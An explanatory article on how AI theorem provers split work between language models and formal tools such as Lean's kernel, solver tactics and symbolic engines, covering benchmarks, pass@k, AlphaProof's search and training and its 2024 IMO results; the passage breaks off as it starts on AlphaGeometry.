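# How AI theorem provers divide the work between a language model and a formal prover

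## The four jobs in machine proof and who can do them

An AI theorem prover is a computer system that uses a trained neural network, now usually a language model, to find proofs of mathematical statements. Programs that prove theorems are much older than language models. In the 1950s, Martin Davis programmed a decision procedure for the arithmetic of addition, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems of symbolic logic. According to Ju and Dong's survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), most early programs struggled because the number of possible lines of argument grows exponentially as proofs become more complex, so a program that tries them all soon runs out of time.

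A language model can suggest which proof steps are worth trying, but it can also produce a plausible but invalid argument. Most AI provers therefore pair the model with a program that applies fixed logical rules. These systems now handle much more than exercises. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, lists formal proofs that confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Both results settled questions that had been open for decades. Systems differ widely in how they divide the work between the model and the program.

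### Lean and its parts

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write statements and proofs as code and checks every step. Examples include Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Most recent AI provers use Lean.

A short theorem is enough to show how Lean works: if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. In Lean's notation, ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and Prop is the type of propositions. The proof here adapts an example in *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's official tutorial.

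```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The commands after `by` are tactics. A tactic changes the current proof state, which consists of the hypotheses available and the goals still to prove. Lean can display the state at any point in the proof:

| After | Hypotheses | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| the start | none | A ∧ B → B ∧ A |
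| `intro h` | h : A ∧ B | B ∧ A |
| `constructor` | h : A ∧ B | B, and separately A |
| `exact h.right` | h : A ∧ B | A |
| `exact h.left` | | none |

The tactic `intro h` assumes the left-hand side and names it h. Then `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves, and `exact` proves each half from h, using the right half of h for B and the left half for A.

As the tactics run, they build a proof term, a single expression that encodes the whole argument. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the term for this theorem as `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`, using P and Q in place of A and B. The term is a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns the pair in reverse order. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the expected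 type.

The kernel, the small trusted part of Lean, performs that check. According to the Lean reference manual, it "does nothing other than check proof terms". Tactics can be long, complicated and even faulty without putting the system at risk, because the kernel checks the term they produce, regardless of how they produced it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, calls tactics "untrusted code". A language model can easily serve as another untrusted source of terms. The kernel cannot determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which the Lean manual treats as a separate question.

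Some tactics do much more of a proof than others. Hubert and colleagues also prove the theorem above with only two, `intro P Q h; simp [h]`, where `simp`, Lean's simplifier, does the taking apart and putting together. Some tactics are themselves solvers. For example, `linarith` runs a symbolic procedure that looks for a proof from linear inequalities among the hypotheses. The number of tactics in a proof is therefore a poor guide to how much of the reasoning a model did.

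Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`. If the last line of the example were `sorry` instead of `exact h.left`, Lean would close the goal, print a warning and continue. A finished proof must not contain any `sorry`. Lean records the gap as an axiom, so anyone can check for gaps by listing the axioms behind a theorem. Benchmark problems typically consist of a formal statement followed by `sorry`, which the prover has to replace with a proof. A proof sketch is a formal proof that has its main steps in place and uses `sorry` for the parts not yet proved.

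Few provers start from bare logic. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions, theorems and tactics, held over 250,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions in December 2025, by Ju and Dong's count. Rothgang's undated slides, *Introduction to Mathlib*, give 285,000 theorems and 770 contributors. A larger library gives a prover more results to use but makes it harder to find the few that matter for its goal. Ju and Dong say this retrieval problem is often the main bottleneck in automated proving.

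### The four jobs

Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime shows the separate jobs more clearly than swapping A and B does, because proving it takes an idea and the swap takes none. The task is to find a prime greater than a given number n.

A person or a machine has to propose each step of a proof. In a modern form of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, one step is to take the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The expression n! + 1 does not appear in the theorem's statement. Hubert and colleagues use this step, which is a single line in Lean, `let p := minFac (n ! + 1)`, to illustrate what their model has to come up with.

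There are always other proposals, such as induction on n, and most lead nowhere. A prover with limited time must choose which attempt to pursue and when to switch to another. The next job is routine deduction. If p, a prime factor of n! + 1, were no larger than n, it would also divide n!, so it would divide 1, which no prime does. A mathematician would hardly bother to write this down, but a formal proof needs every step. The final job is checking the result.

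*VERITAS* (2026), a paper on proof search in Lean, describes a typical pipeline that divides the jobs among different components. A language model generates a batch of candidate tactics, the verifier tests each one, and a search algorithm uses the results to update its estimates of which branches are promising. When the model picks a powerful tactic, that tactic carries out the routine deductions.

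Mistakes in these jobs have different consequences. A bad proposal or a bad choice wastes computation. An error in the routine deductions does no lasting harm if a sound check follows, but an error in the check lets a false theorem through. This is why designers willingly give proposing and choosing to a neural network that is often wrong, and why they disagree mostly about the routine deductions.

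### What "formal prover" can mean

Descriptions of AI systems often mention a language model working with "a formal prover", and the phrase covers at least three different things.

"Formal prover" can mean a checker, such as Lean's kernel, which takes a finished proof and accepts or rejects it. The kernel does not search for proofs, suggest steps or repair a proof, even if only one line is missing.

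It can also mean an environment, which is software around the kernel that runs one tactic at a time, reports the new proof state or an error message, and lets a search return to an earlier state. These reports contain far more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. In an example from *VERITAS*, Lean rejects a proof step because it cites a lemma that does not exist. A retrieval component then finds the name of an existing lemma, and Lean accepts the proof. *VERITAS* argues that a system which reduces such messages to pass or fail has to search for information the verifier has already reported.

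In the strongest sense of the term, a formal prover is a solver, a program that searches for proofs by itself. A small example is `linarith`. Xu (2026), in *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted*, presents a much larger one, VIALEAN, which explores a graph of Lean proof states and can run without a learned model. In that configuration, it solved 122 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems. When a language model can call a strong solver, a good part of its score may therefore come from the solver, at least on problems of that level. Determining what the model contributed requires knowing which kind of formal prover it used.

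### Five ways to share the work

The table shows who does what in the main designs.

| Design | Propose | Choose what to pursue | Finish routine deductions | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step search | Model, one tactic at a time | Search algorithm, often with a learned estimate of difficulty | Solver tactics that the model calls | Proof assistant after each tactic, kernel at the end |
| Symbolic engine with a model | Model, but only new objects such as extra points | Search over the model's suggestions | Symbolic engine | The engine's own rules |
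| Whole-proof generation | Model, the complete formal proof | Nothing during writing; the system samples many proofs and keeps one that passes | Model, with solver tactics it writes into the proof | Proof assistant, after the proof is complete |
| Agent loop | Model, as edits to a draft | Model, or a workflow around it | Solver tactics, sometimes a specialised prover | Proof assistant on every draft, kernel at the end |
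| Informal-first proving | Model, in ordinary mathematical prose | Model, or several models together | Model, in prose | Another model or a human reader; a proof assistant only if someone formalises the proof |

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, is the best-known step-by-step searcher. AlphaGeometry couples a model to a symbolic engine for Olympiad geometry. Hubert and colleagues credit Baldur with pioneering whole-proof generation. Ju and Dong provide examples of the last two designs. Numina-Lean-Agent gives the general coding agent Claude Code access to Lean and to a theorem search engine, while Aletheia has one component write a proof in prose, another look for errors and a third revise the proof.

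Real systems can fit more than one row. Draft, Sketch, and Prove, an influential earlier method, starts with a proof in prose, turns it into a formal sketch with gaps, and uses a small automated prover to fill them. Ju and Dong class it as an agentic approach, although it could equally count as informal-first. AlphaProof Nexus combines two designs by running a general model in an agent loop, where it can pass subgoals to AlphaProof to prove.

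The popular label "end-to-end" blurs these differences further. It suggests a single system that does everything, but people use it for different tasks. *OProver* (2026), a paper on agentic proving, uses it for generating whole Lean proofs. People also apply it to models that go from the problem to a finished proof in prose, as Google's Gemini Deep Think did when it reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2025. A kernel can check the Lean proofs at once, but a competent reader has to check the prose proofs.

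The other label is "neuro-symbolic", for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. In *AlphaGeometry2*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls AlphaProof and both versions of AlphaGeometry flagship examples of the approach. Scientific American describes the definition as "blurry", and it is very blurry in theorem proving, because every design that uses a checker is neuro-symbolic to some degree. Even a language model that writes a whole Lean proof unaided and submits it to the kernel qualifies. The label fits AlphaGeometry better because its symbolic part carries out most of the deduction.

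### Benchmarks and pass@k

Four collections of formal problems come up again and again in comparisons of these designs.

The easiest benchmark is miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. According to *Formal Conjectures*, systems now routinely solve over 99% of it, so it no longer separates the best ones. Some of its original statements were false or had contradictory hypotheses. Hubert and colleagues corrected these before testing AlphaProof, so scores on the original and corrected versions are not strictly comparable.

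For the undergraduate-level benchmark *PutnamBench* (2024), Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues formalised 640 theorems from the Putnam competition by hand. All are in Lean and Isabelle, and many are also in Coq, making 1,692 formal statements. The provers the team tried in 2024 solved only a handful.

The third collection, formal-imo, contains 258 past IMO problems that experts working with Hubert and colleagues wrote in Lean: 107 in algebra, 77 in combinatorics and 74 in number theory. It leaves out geometry because Mathlib lacked the concepts needed to state many geometry problems.

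The Formal Conjectures collection, which shares its name with the paper, includes research problems. Of its 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are solved problems and 2,994 are supporting statements such as textbook results and tests of definitions. Because the collection keeps changing, its maintainers also froze sets of 100 problems for comparisons. The first "solved" set is easier than it sounds because only 50 of its problems are research results and 34 are sanity checks.

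Scores on such benchmarks often take the form pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose that a system solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is about 81%. The formula applies to a single problem, so it is a mistake to use a benchmark's average success rate as p. If a system has a 10% chance on half of a benchmark's problems and no chance on the rest, its pass@1 is also 5%, but its pass@32 is only about 48%, and more attempts cannot raise the rate above 50%.

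A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the attempt that worked. The kernel can do this for formal proofs with little computation, but a person given 32 proofs in prose has to read them all. k also doesn't measure computation, because systems differ in what counts as one attempt. A whole-proof generator produces a single text per attempt, while each AlphaProof attempt in the tests that *Formal Conjectures* describes was a tree search of 1,000 or 16,000 simulations, each of which can involve several candidate tactics.

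## The case for step-by-step search: AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, its step-by-step prover for Lean, in July 2024, and Hubert and colleagues published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025. When DeepMind built it, the best existing provers could solve only a small fraction of the easiest past International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

### Why check every step

The argument for this design starts from a weakness of models that learn mathematics from ordinary text. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that these models can produce plausible but wrong intermediate steps, even though they have orders of magnitude more data to learn from than models trained on formal proofs. These errors are hard to catch automatically. Developers usually compare the final answer with a known solution,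 or have another fallible model compare the reasoning with a reference proof. Both methods rely on an existing solution, so they help little with unsolved problems.

In step-by-step search, Lean reliably checks the proof after every tactic. If a tactic fails, the prover loses only that step, and if it succeeds, the next suggestion starts from the actual state of the proof. A model that writes a whole proof without running it has to track that state itself, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

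Reliable feedback also allows reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi this way. Every proof AlphaProof finds in Lean is a new, correct training example, so its training is not limited to proofs people have written. Hubert and colleagues say that this experience allowed AlphaProof to "move far beyond imitating existing proofs".

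Unlike a Go program, which starts every game from the same empty board and reaches other positions by playing itself, a prover needs a new statement for each new problem. People have written relatively few statements in Lean, so AlphaProof's designers had to find a way to produce them in bulk.

### GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-f prover for the formal language Metamath, had already compared proving with Go. Every step in a Metamath proof applies an earlier theorem after substituting expressions for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, GPT-f can use the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but it has to come up with the third, 4 + 1. The system samples 32 steps for a goal, keeps the valid ones and puts the new goals in a queue. At first the queue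 was ordered by how probable the model had rated the steps leading to each goal. Polu and Sutskever then trained the model to predict whether a search would prove a goal, and ordered the queue by that prediction. After two rounds, the success rate of their 700-million-parameter model had risen from 42.6% to 47.2%. Adding newly found proofs to the training data without the prediction gave only 43.2%. With a larger search budget, the final system proved 56.2% of the held-out test theorems, against 21.2% for the best earlier prover. Twenty-three of its proofs were also added to the Metamath library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

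In 2022, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, changed how the search handles a step that leaves several subgoals. The step is useful only if the prover can prove every subgoal, so their search explores them all at once and multiplies their estimated chances of success. They also updated the model every few minutes as new proofs came in. On a held-out set of Metamath theorems, a model trained only on human proofs proved 65.4%, and training on the statements of those theorems, without their proofs, raised this to 82.6%. The gain did not come only from more attempts, since in a smaller comparison with equal numbers of attempts, the fixed model levelled off at 66% and the one that kept learning passed 74%. In Lean, the system solved 41% of the miniF2F test problems. Lample and colleagues expected the existing collections of statements to run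 short as training material, and thought generating new theorems automatically would be one of the next milestones.

### The Lean environment

Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a one-player game. A position is a Lean proof state, which the network receives as text, and a move is a tactic, also written as text. Each attempt begins with a statement and ends when the system completes a proof or uses up its computing budget.

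The team built software around Lean 4 to run this game at scale, and it works on many proof states in parallel. It also loads Mathlib, whose solver tactics automate part of the deduction. The team added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics for routine manipulation, and many of these additions are now part of Mathlib.

A tactic counts as successful only if it runs without an error, contains no `sorry` and leaves a type-correct partial proof. When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, the software makes a separate state for each one. In each state, it closes the other subgoals with a private placeholder so that the search can work on one subgoal at a time.

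The software can also replace a goal with its negation, which lets AlphaProof look for a disproof the same way it looks for a proof. Other changes improve speed and stability. Compiling frequently used tactics to C made some of them six times faster. Every tactic has a time limit, and the size of numbers is capped, because a single calculation with a huge number could otherwise hold up the search.

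### Why a split goal takes the minimum

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a state that needs five more tactics has a return of −5. Maximising the return means finding a short proof.

This definition needs an extra rule for goals that split. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that need 9 tactics and 1 tactic, while another leaves two that need 5 each. Adding the returns would give −10 in both cases. AlphaProof instead takes the minimum return, which is −9 for the first split and −5 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

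Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is the more natural choice, since it would minimise the total number of tactics. They chose the minimum because it encourages the system to divide a goal into parts of similar difficulty. The value of a state therefore measures only the longest branch of the remaining proof, so AlphaProof does not penalise a step for creating many easy subgoals. Lample and colleagues instead multiply the subgoals' chances of being proved. Ten subgoals with a 90% chance each have a joint chance of only about 35%, so their search gives a lower score to a step that creates many subgoals, even easy ones.

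### The network

AlphaProof's proof network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Its encoder converts the text of the proof state into an internal representation used by two outputs, the policy and the value. The policy is a decoder that writes tactics. The value estimates the return, which in effect means estimating how many tactics the longest remaining branch will take.

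A single network can propose steps and help choose which attempt to pursue, because both outputs depend on the same representation of the proof state.

### How the search chooses a tactic

The search builds a tree through repeated simulations, with proof states as nodes and tactics as branches. Each simulation starts at the original statement and follows existing branches to a state that the search has not yet expanded. It then adds new tactics there and sends the new value estimate back up the path.

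At each state s on the way down, the search follows the tactic a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

The first term, Q(s, a), measures how good the tactic looks so far. If the search estimates that n steps remain, then Q = γ^(n − 1), where γ is a discount factor that Hubert and colleagues set to 0.99. Q is 1 when one step remains, about 0.91 when 10 remain and about 0.61 when 50 remain.

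The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a from state s, and the sum under the square root counts the tries of all tactics from that state. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a tactic more often and grows as it tries the others. The factor c(s) scales the bonus and rises from about 0.001 at a new state to about 0.27 after 1,000 visits.

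The last factor, π(a | s), is the probability that the policy gives to the tactic. The temperature τ controls how much this probability matters, and at the published setting of 200 it has little effect. A tactic with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.997, and one with probability 0.005 still has a weight of 0.974. The policy therefore influences the search mostly by determining which tactics enter the tree.

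For example, suppose a state has 100 visits split between two tactics, A and B. The search estimates 12 remaining steps through A and 14 through B, and both policy weights are treated as 1. With 80 visits to A and 20 to B, the scores are about 0.899 and 0.893, so the search follows A again. With 95 visits to A and 5 to B, B's score rises to about 0.931 and the search tries B, even though its estimate is still two steps longer.

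For a tactic it hasn't tried yet, the search takes the network's estimate for the current state and assumes 32 extra steps. This keeps it from spending many simulations on untried tactics when one it has tried is going well.

### Adding new states and splitting goals

When a simulation reaches an unexpanded state, the policy generates six tactics, Lean runs them, and the search discards the invalid ones. If several tactics lead to the same state, ignoring the names and order of the hypotheses, the search keeps only one, favoring shorter text and less running time. This matters because Lean has many ways to write the same step.

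Most states are OR nodes, where one successful tactic is enough. A tactic that splits a goal creates an AND node, where the prover has to prove every subgoal. Together, these nodes form an AND–OR tree.

At an AND node, the search drops the subgoals it has already proved and replaces Q with 1 − Q, which gives priority to the hardest one left. If one subgoal appears to need 3 more steps and another 20, their values of 1 − Q are about 0.02 and 0.17. Starting with the hardest subgoal makes sense because proving the easy ones doesn't help if it turns out to be impossible. Estimates of difficulty can be wrong, so the formula also has a much larger exploration bonus at these nodes, with a multiplier of 64, which keeps the search coming back to the other subgoals. The search passes the minimum value over the subgoals back up the tree, which matches the definition of the return.

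### Progressive sampling

The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the six sampled at a state may not include a useful one, and searching further below them will not help if so. Sampling many more at every state would waste computation, because most states do not lead to a proof. AlphaProof therefore uses progressive sampling, which adds tactics only at states that the search visits often.

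Let N(s) be the number of visits to a state and n(s) the number of times the policy has already produced a batch of tactics there. On reaching the state again, the search requests another batch if

n(s) ≤ C · N(s)^α.

Hubert and colleagues use batches of six tactics, with C = 0.01 and α = 0.6. After the first batch, n(s) is 1, so the second arrives when N(s)^0.6 reaches 100, at 2,155 visits. The state then has up to 12 tactics. A third batch arrives at about 6,840 visits and a fourth at about 13,400.

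In an AlphaProof search of 4,000 simulations, a state gets a second batch of tactics only if more than half of the simulations pass through it, so only the original statement and perhaps a few states on the most promising path get extra tactics. GPT-f sampled 32 steps at every goal it expanded, so AlphaProof's search is much narrower at most states.

AlphaProof also never commits to a move, unlike the game-playing system it is based on. A Go program has to play a stone before its opponent replies, but a prover has no opponent and can return to any earlier state. AlphaProof therefore keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can abandon a long line of reasoning at any time.

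### The final check

AlphaProof's search environment uses private axioms to close subgoals temporarily and to turn statements into their negations, so a success recorded there does not by itself establish that a proof is valid. When AlphaProof finds a proof or disproof, the standard Lean program checks a complete file containing the statement and the proof. Another command then confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three commonly accepted built-in axioms, which rules out any remaining use of the private ones.

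The check applies to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib. In November 2025, a reader copied one of the published proofs into Lean and got an error at `field_simp`, a tactic whose behaviour had since changed. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Wieser (2025) explained where to find the version the team had used.

### Training on 80 million statements

The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from public code and mathematical writing. They excluded all Lean code, partly to keep out formal solutions to the benchmark problems. They then used supervised fine-tuning on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. This taught the network Lean's syntax and gave it an initial estimate of how long proofs tend to be. This fine-tuning took only about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of computation on one of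 Google's AI chips).

To get enough statements for reinforcement learning, the team used autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team used these translations to train a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as a translator. The translator then produced new translations of problems that already had an expert version, and a fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove each one equivalent to the expert's. The team added the translations that passed this test to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with different versions of each problem.

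Many of these were misformalisations, formal statements that do not say what the original meant. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct 60% of the time. Such errors do little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a precise claim that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. They would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to know whether the original theorem was true. Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaProof often resolved the incorrect versions quickly and that some were interesting problems in their own right.

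During the main training phase, a program called the matchmaker picks a statement and assigns AlphaProof either to prove it or to disprove it, with equal probability. It strongly favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. A statement that AlphaProof has tried and failed to solve eight times gets a tenth of the normal weight, and one that it has proved twelve times in a row gets a thousandth. Once AlphaProof has disproved a statement, the matchmaker drops it. The limit on each attempt starts at 250 simulations and rises after failures to a maximum of 16,000.

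The network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs. A tenth of each training batch still comes from Mathlib, and the rest from AlphaProof's own results. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Producing the statements took about 100,000 more TPU-days.

The main benefit of the training was that AlphaProof needed less search. The final network solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more. This is good evidence that the system can improve on what it learned from human proofs, since those earlier versions had started from the same Mathlib examples. But people still supplied the million original problems, as well as the library and tactics that every proof uses.

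### Learning during the test

Some problems remain unsolved even after a long search. The network learns only from successes, so it learns nothing from repeated failures on a hard problem. Test-time reinforcement learning addresses this by training AlphaProof on variants of the problem, some of which are easy enough to solve.

Gemini writes the variants, guided by 791 example pairs. It may simplify the problem, generalise it, propose a lemma or break it into parts. A separate program systematically changes the hypotheses and goals. The system then generates further variants from the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. After removing duplicates and anything that is not valid Lean, it has hundreds of thousands of statements related to a single problem.

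AlphaProof then repeats the earlier training process, starting from the fully trained network but using only the target problem and its variants as tasks. It gradually specializes in that problem. Once it proves the target, the matchmaker stops assigning work on it. The variants don't have to be true, and Gemini doesn't have to understand the solution, because Lean checks every result.

### Results at each compute budget

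Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on the corrected miniF2F, on formal-imo and on 189 held-out problems from PutnamBench. The budgets are averages per problem and exclude the main training.

| Method | Compute per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
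| With test-time learning | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With test-time learning | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved a third of the Olympiad problems with only two minutes on a single chip. At that budget, it also did far better on PutnamBench-test than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, which had solved 5.3%. We can infer little about efficiency from this gap, because the paper's table gives no compute budgets for the other systems.

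More search helped, but it took far more computation. Going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem multiplied the computation by 360 and added about 11 percentage points on each of the two harder collections. Going from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days multiplied it by another 1,000 and added about 15 points on formal-imo and 17 on PutnamBench-test. At 500 TPU-days for each of 258 problems, the formal-imo test would have used 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training phase.

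Test-time learning takes a lot of compute, but it does more than extend the search. It solved many new problems within the first 50 TPU-days, and on PutnamBench-test it gained another 10.6 points between 50 and 500 TPU-days. The gains varied by subject, with combinatorics far behind algebra and number theory.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

The July 2024 Olympiad was a test of AlphaProof on problems that could not have been in its training data. The team stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organisers released the six problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, agreed to mark the solutions by the official rules.

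People translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. The judges had said they cared more about whether the system could solve the formal problems than whether it could translate them. Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts' attempts on the first day failed. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so human translation may not have been essential to the official result.

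Four of the five problems asked for an answer, such as all the numbers with a certain property, as well as a proof. Wieser (2024) confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, on the Lean community's forum, that the formal statements left the answer blank. The team used the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, with access to Python, to generate 500 candidate answers for each problem, and the correct answer was always among them.

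AlphaProof then searched for up to ten minutes per candidate to try to disprove the wrong ones. It eliminated 99% of them for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. A general language model made the guesses, and the formal system filtered them and produced the proofs.

With test-time learning, AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 in two to three days each. Problem 6 was the hardest of the competition, and only five contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem, in 19 seconds once it had the formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. All four solutions received full marks, which gave the combined system 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points.

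Gowers called one of the constructions "very impressive" and well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. The system's score is only loosely comparable with those of human medallists, because contestants have just two sessions of four and a half hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician active in the Lean community, joked in Wieser's forum thread that the students would also have solved far more problems if they had been given three days for each.

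The proofs were strange. Floris van Doorn, another mathematician in the thread, pointed out that the solution to Problem 2 begins with a valid but pointless induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The whole argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. A penalty for every tactic should discourage such unnecessary steps, but the search stops at the first complete proof it finds and does not simplify it afterward. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought the odd style suggested that AlphaProof was closer to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than to a model that had read human proofs. That fits the designers' account of how it learned, but it also means that people may struggle to learn anything from its proofs.

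### What its designers concede

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic research groups, and that taking days over one hard problem shows the need for more efficient methods. They describe the work as foundational research that others may later be able to do with fewer resources.

AlphaProof's range of mathematics is also limited. Gaps in geometry made AlphaGeometry 2 necessary, and AlphaProof's successes are mainly in school and undergraduate competitions, where the problems draw on a fixed and familiar set of concepts.

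Buzzard made a similar point in 2024, arguing that Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques and that research is very different. Morrison was more hopeful. A mathematician working on a large problem often wonders whether some smaller statement is true, and Morrison thought a reliable yes would be useful even if nobody could follow the proof.

Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematical research also involves building theories, which means adding new concepts to the library as well as proving statements about existing ones. They do not know how well test-time learning would work for theory building, and they consider it an open problem to give an AI system a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful.

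## The case for leaving deduction to a symbolic engine

Many steps in a proof follow from known facts by fixed rules, and conventional programs have performed these steps quickly for decades. These programs are much worse at introducing something the problem does not mention, such as an extra point in a diagram. The oldest way to divide the work therefore leaves deduction to a symbolic engine, a rule-based program without a learned model, and relies on another source for such additions. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces research on adding points to geometry problems back to 1959.

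A language model now usually supplies the new idea in a proof, and a symbolic engine does the deduction. The main argument for this division is that the model has to get only a few choices right. It can also make many wrong guesses, because the engine can test each one with little computation.

### A two-line proof by AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a step-by-step searcher, but some of its proofs divide the work in just this way. Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad gives four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 whose sum is 1, and asks for a proof that

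(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d < 1.

The proof that Hubert and colleagues print has two tactics. The first removes the awkward powers with a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM). For non-negative numbers x, y, z, w and non-negative weights p, q, r, s that sum to 1, it states that

x^p · y^q · z^r · w^s ≤ px + qy + rz + sw.

AlphaProof uses a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as the weights, which gives

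a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

It is now enough to prove the polynomial inequality (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1. At (a, b, c, d) = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the left side is 2.0 × 0.30 = 0.60, slightly more than the original expression's value of about 0.56. The second tactic, `nlinarith`, has to prove the inequality for all allowed values. AlphaProof gives it the AM–GM bound and four facts about cubes as hints.

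### How nlinarith uses the hints

`nlinarith` extends `linarith`, the solver for linear inequalities. To prove an inequality, `linarith` assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. Mathlib's documentation gives an example with three hypotheses, written here with zero on the right:

- 2x − 3y < 0
- −4x + 2z < 0
- 12y − 4z < 0

Multiplying the three inequalities by 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves 0 < 0, which is impossible. `linarith` finds the multipliers with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation. Lean then checks the sum.

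`nlinarith` adds facts before running the same search. For every square in the hypotheses or the goal, it adds the fact that the square is at least zero. It also multiplies the available inequalities in pairs and adds each resulting inequality as a fact. The linear search then treats each distinct product of variables as a separate variable.

In the Olympiad problem, this is how the AM–GM bound combines with the factor a + 2b + 3c + 4d. Let S be a² + b² + c² + d² and P be the product of powers, so that the bound becomes S − P ≥ 0. The problem's hypotheses say that a − b, b − c, c − d and d are not negative, and `nlinarith` can multiply S − P by each of them. Adding those four products with multipliers 1, 3, 6 and 10 gives (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(S − P) ≥ 0, because

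(a − b) + 3(b − c) + 6(c − d) + 10d = a + 2b + 3c + 4d.

The other four hints apply `pow_three`, the theorem that x³ = x · (x · x), to a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. They put the square of each difference into the input, though the theorem is true of every number and looks useless as a hint. `nlinarith` then adds the fact that each square is at least zero and multiplies it by the other inequalities, which gives the search more cubic terms. A person would more likely have supplied the squares directly.

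The remaining inequality also has a proof by hand of the same general kind. Since a + b + c + d = 1, the 1 on the right-hand side equals (a + b + c + d)³. Subtracting the left-hand side from this leaves

a²(b − d) + b²(2a − b − d) + c²(2a + b − 2c − d) + d²(2a + b − 3d) + 6(abc + abd + acd + bcd).

The ordering of the variables makes the first four terms non-negative, and the last is positive. At the test point the sum is 0.40, which matches 1 − 0.60. `nlinarith` finds this kind of combination automatically, though it may find a different one. It could not have produced the AM–GM step, because it treats an expression like a^a as another unknown.

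### AlphaGeometry's loop

AlphaProof has to decide when to call a solver and what to give it. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University introduced in January 2024, divides the work more strictly. Its symbolic engine does all the deduction, and its language model only adds points to the diagram.

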